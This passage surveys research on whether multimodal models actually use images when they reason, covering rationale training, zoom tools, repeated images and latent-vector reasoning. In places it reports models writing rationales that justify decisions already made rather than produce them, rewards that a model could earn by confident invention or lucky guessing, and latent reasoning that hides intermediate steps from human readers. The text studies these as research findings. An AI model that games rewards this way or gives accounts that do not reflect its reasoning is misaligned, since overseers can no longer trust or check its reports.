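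Several later methods address weaknesses in this first group. *PRPO* (2026) concentrates training on the few words in a rationale that depend on the picture, whereas PAPO treats every token alike. *SIVA-RL* (2026) criticises methods that decide how an edit should affect a prediction based only on the edit's type. If a mask covers only the background, for example, a good model's answer should stay the same. *VC-OPD* (2026) applies similar comparisons between original and altered pictures to distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's predictions. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) first trains the model to imitate grounded rationales, then rewards it based only on its answers. It reports better accuracy and less reasoning that the picture doesn't support.

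### Can rationales improve while the cited evidence matters less?

Training a model to imitate good rationales can make its text more accurate without making it rely more on the evidence it cites. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* by asking models whether an image persuades people of a message, a judgement that has no single correct explanation. Untrained models tended to call an image persuasive simply because it showed something related to the message. One model called an image persuasive for the message "Make coffee at home", citing the coffee machine it showed, though people had rated the image unpersuasive.

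The researchers gave larger models the images with the correct labels and had them write rationales from several perspectives. They varied the prompts, requesting either evidence on both sides or only supporting evidence, and a focus on either the whole scene or details. They then trained four small models, each on about 5,700 of these rationales.

Lee and colleagues measured three properties of the resulting rationales. A rationale is grounded if GPT-6 Astra judges that the image supports its claims, and consistent if GPT-5 can derive the model's decision from it. For sensitivity, an image editor weakens the evidence that the rationale cites, and the researchers calculate

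$$\Delta = \log P(\hat{y} \mid I, m) - \log P(\hat{y} \mid I', m)$$

where *ŷ* is the model's original decision, *m* the message, *I* the original image and *I′* the edited one. The decision counts as sensitive if Δ is above zero, meaning that the model has become less confident in it. These are the averages for the four models:

| | Untrained | Answer-only reward | Training on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
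| Accuracy of the decision | 56.5% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| Groundedness | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Consistency | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

Training on rationales made the models' own rationales match the image better, but weakening the cited evidence lowered the models' confidence less often. The researchers suggest that the trained models cite more details, including some that matter little to the decision. The teachers had the correct label before they wrote their rationales, so the small models learned from justifications of decisions already made. That could teach them to write rationales that fit their decisions without teaching them to use that reasoning to decide.

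The fall in sensitivity may partly reflect how the models react to edits in general. Random edits, made without reference to the rationale, lowered confidence in 53.4% of cases before training on rationales and 47.3% afterwards. Subtracting these rates leaves 21.7 points before training and 18.4 after, so the fall is about 3 points instead of 9.

The results also differed across the four models. After training, sensitivity fell from 79.5% to 57.2% in LLaVA but rose from 63.4% to 69.3% in Gemma, although according to the paper's appendix, the untrained version had the highest sensitivity for all four. The groundedness scores are approximate because GPT-6 Astra's agreement with human judges was moderate (0.42, where 1 is perfect), and it was usually stricter than they were.

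### Do the gains carry over to other tasks and larger models?

Perception-R1 trained on only 1,442 geometry problems but scored 60.8% on MMMU's university-level questions, compared with 58.0% for ordinary GRPO. Vision-SR1 raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, from 31.1% with an answer-only reward to 44.2%. The same method gained only 2.3 points with a different base model, MiMo-VL-7B.

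Higher scores on general benchmarks are weak evidence that a model has learned to use images, since training without images can produce much of the usual improvement. The crowded-scene training in *Same Reward, Different Skills* provides better evidence, because the skill it taught carried over to grounding tasks independent of the training data. On the crowded scenes, the model found none of the targets when grey images replaced the real ones.

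OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5's training rewards admitting that an image is missing. This teaches a model to detect a missing image rather than to use one it has been given.

All the training results above come from open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A setting for PAPO's bonus that worked for the 3-billion-parameter model made the 7-billion one collapse, so the larger model needed more careful control. Much larger models might need different safeguards.

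## Does looking again, or reasoning without words, help?

Training can make a model more likely to use the image tokens it already has. Developers have also tried supplying the evidence again while the model reasons. Some models zoom in on parts of an image or receive the whole image again. In another design, a text-only model sends questions to a separate model that can process images. LatentOmni, from Dai and colleagues, replaces some of the written reasoning with internal vectors.

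### How much of the gain comes from the zoom tool?

A model with a zoom tool writes the coordinates of a region of the image. A program enlarges that region, converts it into new image tokens and adds them to the sequence before the model continues. Developers call this "thinking with images". Zooming in can correct misperceptions that closer attention to the original tokens could not, because a small object in a large photograph may take up only a few of those tokens.

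But training a model to zoom also gives it thousands of visual questions to practise on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool and a reward for correct answers, then tested 21 checkpoints from each run with and without the tool. The change in accuracy with the tool is

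$$f_{\text{with}}(t) = f_{\text{without}}(t) + \left[G(t) - G(0)\right]$$

where *f*<sub>without</sub> is the change in accuracy without the tool and *G* is the tool's advantage at each point in training. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 65% with the tool and from 48% to 60% without it. Of the 15 points gained, 12 also appear without the tool, and the other three come from the tool's advantage growing from two points to five.

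Summed over the whole run, the tool accounted for 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL. The measure counts rises and falls alike, so these percentages aren't shares of the gain. In Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank because accuracy without it rose faster. When the researchers trained the models without the tool, accuracy on unaided questions ended up almost the same (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL). Practice with close-ups therefore did little for the models' unaided vision.

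The tool can still be useful. Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already taught it to zoom, scored 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it, apparently before the new training. Qwen2.5-VL had not been taught to zoom, and the tool lowered its score from 48.4% to 42.2%. The new training mainly taught both models to avoid this kind of harm. They made fewer mistakes on questions they could answer without the tool, but they got little better at using it on the hardest questions.

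The researchers also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the zoom tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with it. The model never zoomed on 271 of them, though it should have on 82 of the 100 that the researchers sampled. It did zoom on the other 99, but chose the wrong region 52 times. In 37 cases, the close-up showed enough for a person to answer, but the model still got it wrong.

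### Are most of the close-ups unnecessary?

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* compares direct answers with zooming, and also replaces each close-up with a random part of the same image as soon as the model asks for it. The model can react to the replacement, which it can't do when researchers alter a finished rationale. These are the results on V* Bench:

| Model | Direct answer | With zoom | With random close-ups |
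|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes behaves as it did in the earlier tests, where corrupted close-ups left its answers unchanged. The last three models do process the returned close-ups. They often detected that a close-up didn't match their request and made another call, and Mini-o3 reached its call limit in 84.8% of cases. Making the models answer at that point recovered only part of the loss.

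The paper's main claim, that a minority of attempts produces the gain, is partly true by definition, because an attempt counts as effective only if at least one close-up favoured the correct answer more than a random one would have. A more informative finding is that Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when the correct option was already ahead by more than 0.95 in probability, so those close-ups could contribute almost nothing.

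Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to make fewer needless calls, both for close-ups and for other tools such as web search. A response with *T* calls earns

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{T+1} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct response scores 1 with no calls, 0.5 with one call and 0.25 with three. The algorithm compares these scores only among correct responses, so a model gains nothing by giving up early on a hard question. It calculates the accuracy reward separately because, in a combined reward, a small penalty for calls would be lost in the variation in accuracy, while a large one would discourage useful calls.

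In the paper's main comparison, the share of questions with tool calls fell from 98% after ordinary training to 2%. Accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.1% on V* Bench and from 51.0% to 54.1% on questions that require reasoning about scientific charts. Yan and colleagues conclude that needless calls hurt accuracy, but the support for this is mixed. V* Bench accuracy was 88.0% with a slightly smaller weight on the tool reward and 87.4% with a slightly larger one, both below the 88.7% from ordinary training. On the other four benchmarks in the comparison, all three weights raised accuracy.

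So most of the calls were unnecessary, but a low call rate doesn't show that a model's answers are grounded in the picture. The reward counts only calls and correct answers, so a model that guesses correctly without using the picture can earn the maximum. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) comes closer to rewarding the use of evidence, because it rewards a zoom by its effect on the model's next turn, compared with that of a bad zoom.

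### Does it help to supply the whole image again?

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) started by removing the image partway through the reasoning of QVQ-72B, an early thinking model. They excluded the maths questions it could answer from text alone. Accuracy fell only from 43.1% to 40.9% when they removed the image halfway, but by about 20 points when they removed it early. The researchers infer that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half of its reasoning. But as with the similar experiment by Sammani and Deligiannis, the model may have taken what it needed from the image by then.

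Their remedy, Take-along Visual Conditioning, tests whether a second look has anything to add. Halfway through a rationale, the method inserts a sentence such as "Let me see the image again", followed by the image tokens. To save space, it averages each block of 4 × 4 tokens into one. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B on rationales with such an interruption and repeated the interruption in use. These are average scores on three maths benchmarks:

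| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9% |
| Ordinary training on the same collection of rationales | 38.3% |
| Image returns only in use | 41.0% |
| Image returns only in training | 41.4% |
| Image returns in both | 43.2% |

About half of the gain comes from ordinary training. Most of the rest remains even if the image is never shown again during use, which suggests that the model partly learned a habit of checking.

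The second copy may help because it comes later in the sequence. The first copy usually comes before the question, so the model can't use the question to pick out relevant details. When it processes the second copy, it can draw on both the question and the reasoning so far. The second copy can hardly help by restoring the image's share of attention. In the earlier example with 576 image tokens and 2,000 tokens of reasoning, adding 36 compressed tokens would raise that share from 6.6% to 6.9%.

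The inserted sentence may also account for much of the improvement. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* reports that inserting either the image or a sentence like "I have to look back" at four points in a rationale sharply raised attention to the image and improved reasoning. Inserting the sentence with a blank image would show how much the picture contributes. If the sentence is enough, using it alone would also require less computation. Chen and colleagues, who developed Remember-R1, object to supplying images again because of the computation involved.

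### Can a model learn to look again by itself?

A user's request to check the image can make a model recover from a mistake that its own "wait" doesn't fix. In *Reflect to Inform*, Lv and colleagues tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to re-examine the image without such a request and without new image tokens. The model answered each training question eight times. The researchers then gave it its own reasoning back with one of three prompts:

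- If all eight answers were correct, the prompt asked for more visual detail.
- If only some were correct, the prompt for a correct attempt asked the model to verify its evidence.
- For a wrong attempt at such a question, the prompt asked it to find the error.

The model first trained on the reflections that led to correct answers. It then trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards for the answer, the format and the reflection.

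Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 83.8% on V* Bench and from 68.2% to 71.2% on MathVista. The V* Bench score is about the same as DeepEyes's, a model that can zoom. However, a third of the reinforcement learning data came from a V* dataset, so the model may have trained on similar questions.

The reward for reflection relies on a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge whether a reflection contains new information from the image. Because that model has no access to the image, a confidently stated invention could earn the reward. Lv and colleagues credit this reward with much of the improvement, but their ablation doesn't test the rest of the reinforcement learning without it.

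One of their own examples shows that a model's reflection can be empty. The question gives a chord of length 10 and asks for the diameter of the circle, which is 10√2. After reinforcement learning, the model first calculates a diameter of 5√2. It then "re-examines" the image, calculates a diameter of 10, and states that the length is 10√2. The answer is correct, but neither calculation supports it. A later round of training made the model detect the contradiction.

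Attention to the image rose during reflections, and in one example it moved to the dustpan that the question was about. This is consistent with a real check, but it doesn't show that the new attention changed the answer.

### What if one model looks and another reasons?

*Mitigating Visual Context Degradation in Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models without training either. The reasoner, Qwen3-32B, takes only text. It first asks the observer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for a general description of the image. It then decides whether it has enough information to answer, and if not, asks more specific questions. The standard setting allows two rounds with up to three questions each.

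| System | MathVision | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer alone | 25.4% | 47.9% | 41.1% |
| Both, one round | 41.7% | 55.0% | 48.2% |
| Both, two rounds | 46.6% | 56.6% | 47.2% |
| Both, three rounds | 45.1% | 57.0% | 48.7% |
| Both, four rounds | 42.9% | 56.2% | 46.3% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round, so it is probably due more to the larger, stronger reasoner than to repeated looking. MathVision was the only benchmark where further questions clearly helped. When the researchers stopped the reasoner from thinking before it wrote, the MathVision score fell from 46.6% to 36.8%. A run with no observer would show how many of these problems Qwen3-32B can solve from the text alone.

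Suppose the observer reports four chairs when there are three. A single model could still detect the conflict with the picture, but this reasoner has only the report, so its answer will be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct. The textual bottleneck that Dai and colleagues describe applies here, because any detail the observer leaves out is lost unless the reasoner asks for it.

Errors also accumulate. If a problem depends on five facts and the observer has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Follow-up questions can help, and in one example they changed a count of kangaroos from 15 to the correct 14. But the reasoner can't check either count against the picture, and an observer that misreads a picture once may well misread it the same way again. A better observer helps more reliably. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter observer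 with a 72-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on LogicVista from 52.8% to 60.6%.

This design makes the reasoning easier to check. All the reasoner's information about the picture is in the observer's written answers, so a person can compare each answer with the picture. The reasoner may still ignore an answer and rely on its language prior instead.

### How does LatentOmni reason without words?

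LatentOmni goes the other way and keeps some of the evidence out of words. Imagine a video in which a glass breaks off-screen and a dog turns its head, with a question about what startled the dog. The model would work roughly like this:

1. It writes ordinary text, perhaps that it needs to check the moment before the dog turns.
2. It produces a special trigger token that switches it from words to vectors.
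3. It computes a vector in its last layer. Instead of converting this vector into a word, it feeds the vector back in as the next input.
4. It repeats this until it has 40 vectors, called latent states. The first 32 are for vision and the other eight for sound.
5. The system inserts a stop token, and the model continues in words, with the latent states still in its context.

Dai and colleagues built this on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using 35,000 examples that mark which segments of a video matter for each step. During training, the model's own encoders turn a marked segment into features, which the researchers compress into 32 visual and eight audio vectors. These serve as targets *a<sub>k</sub>* for the latent states *z<sub>k</sub>*:

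$$L_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{k=1}^{40} \lVert z_k - a_k \rVert^2$$

A second loss teaches the model which sights and sounds belong to the same moment. For the visual features *v<sub>t</sub>* and audio features *s<sub>t</sub>* at time *t*, half of it is the average over all moments of

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v_t, s_t)/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\text{sim}(v_t, s_{t'})/\tau)}$$

where sim measures similarity and τ is a learned scale. The other half starts from the sound and looks for the matching picture. If the scaled similarity is 2 for the right sound and 0 for two others, the right one gets a share of 79% and the loss is 0.24. Sights and sounds from the same moment also share a time stamp in the model's position codes.

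The third loss is the usual one for predicting text. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.005\,L_{\text{latent}} + L_{\text{sync}}$$

### Do the latent states improve the answers?

Dai and colleagues compare LatentOmni with two controls that start from the same model. One learns from the written rationales alone, and the other trains on the same dataset without latent reasoning.

| Benchmark | Base model | Text reasoning | Ordinary training | LatentOmni | LatentOmni without *L*<sub>latent</sub> |
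|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 62.9% | 65.6% | 62.0% | 67.4% | 61.0% |
| WorldSense | 45.4% | 46.6% | 47.5% | 48.9% | 45.2% |
| OmniVideoBench | 29.3% | 33.2% | 30.5% | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| LVOmniBench | 32.0% | 32.1% | 33.2% | 35.1% | 30.2% |

Training on text reasoning raised the base model's scores on all four benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on LVOmniBench, so the results don't show that reasoning in words harms the model. On Daily-Omni, this training accounts for 2.7 points of LatentOmni's 4.5-point gain. Adding latent states raised scores further, by 1.4 to 2.2 points over the better control on each benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 81.4% on Daily-Omni, so LatentOmni remains far behind stronger models.

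The last column of the table is the best evidence for LatentOmni's design. Without the targets, the model still computes latent states but does worse than the base model on three of the four benchmarks, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. But the targets also contain information about which parts of the video matter, which the text-reasoning control doesn't get in this form. Some of LatentOmni's advantage may come from this guidance rather than from reasoning in vectors.

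One result on OmniVideoBench fits the theory poorly. If words lose the fine structure of sounds, latent states should help most with questions about sounds. LatentOmni did better than text reasoning on questions about music and speech, but worse on questions about other sounds (30.2% against 32.0%).

Latent states can also be wrong. After training, no marked segment supplies the right features, so the model must predict them. Because it was trained to minimise squared error, it tends to predict the average of the possibilities when it is unsure. If a feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the best prediction is 0, which matches neither. A latent state could therefore represent what usually happens in such a scene, much as the language prior favours a likely word.

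LatentOmni attends more to the sound and video than the text-reasoning control does, which Dai and colleagues present as evidence of robust grounding. But high attention doesn't show that a model is using the input, as the knockout experiments by Suharitdamrong and colleagues illustrated. A better test, which the paper's ablations don't include, would be to replace the 40 states with those from another video just before the text resumes. If the answer stayed the same, the states probably didn't determine it.

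### What does a reader lose?

A reader of LatentOmni's reasoning sees text, a gap where the latent states occur, and then more text. Dai and colleagues don't translate the latent states into words because, they write, the result would be "uninterpretable tokens". In the dog example, the text after the gap might be "The breaking glass startled it". A reader could check that statement against the recording, but couldn't tell whether the latent states represented the sound of glass or a typical kitchen accident. If the statement were false, the reader couldn't tell whether the model had misheard the sound or lost the evidence later.

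A close-up is easier for a reader to check, since anyone can see whether it shows the right object. Replacing some of the words in a written rationale with vectors removes intermediate claims that a reader could have found to be false, although written rationales are already less complete than they look.

Researchers might be able to recover some of this by searching a recording for the segments that the latent states resemble most, because training pulls those states towards the features of particular segments. The search could show which moment the model had represented, but not whether the answer depended on it.
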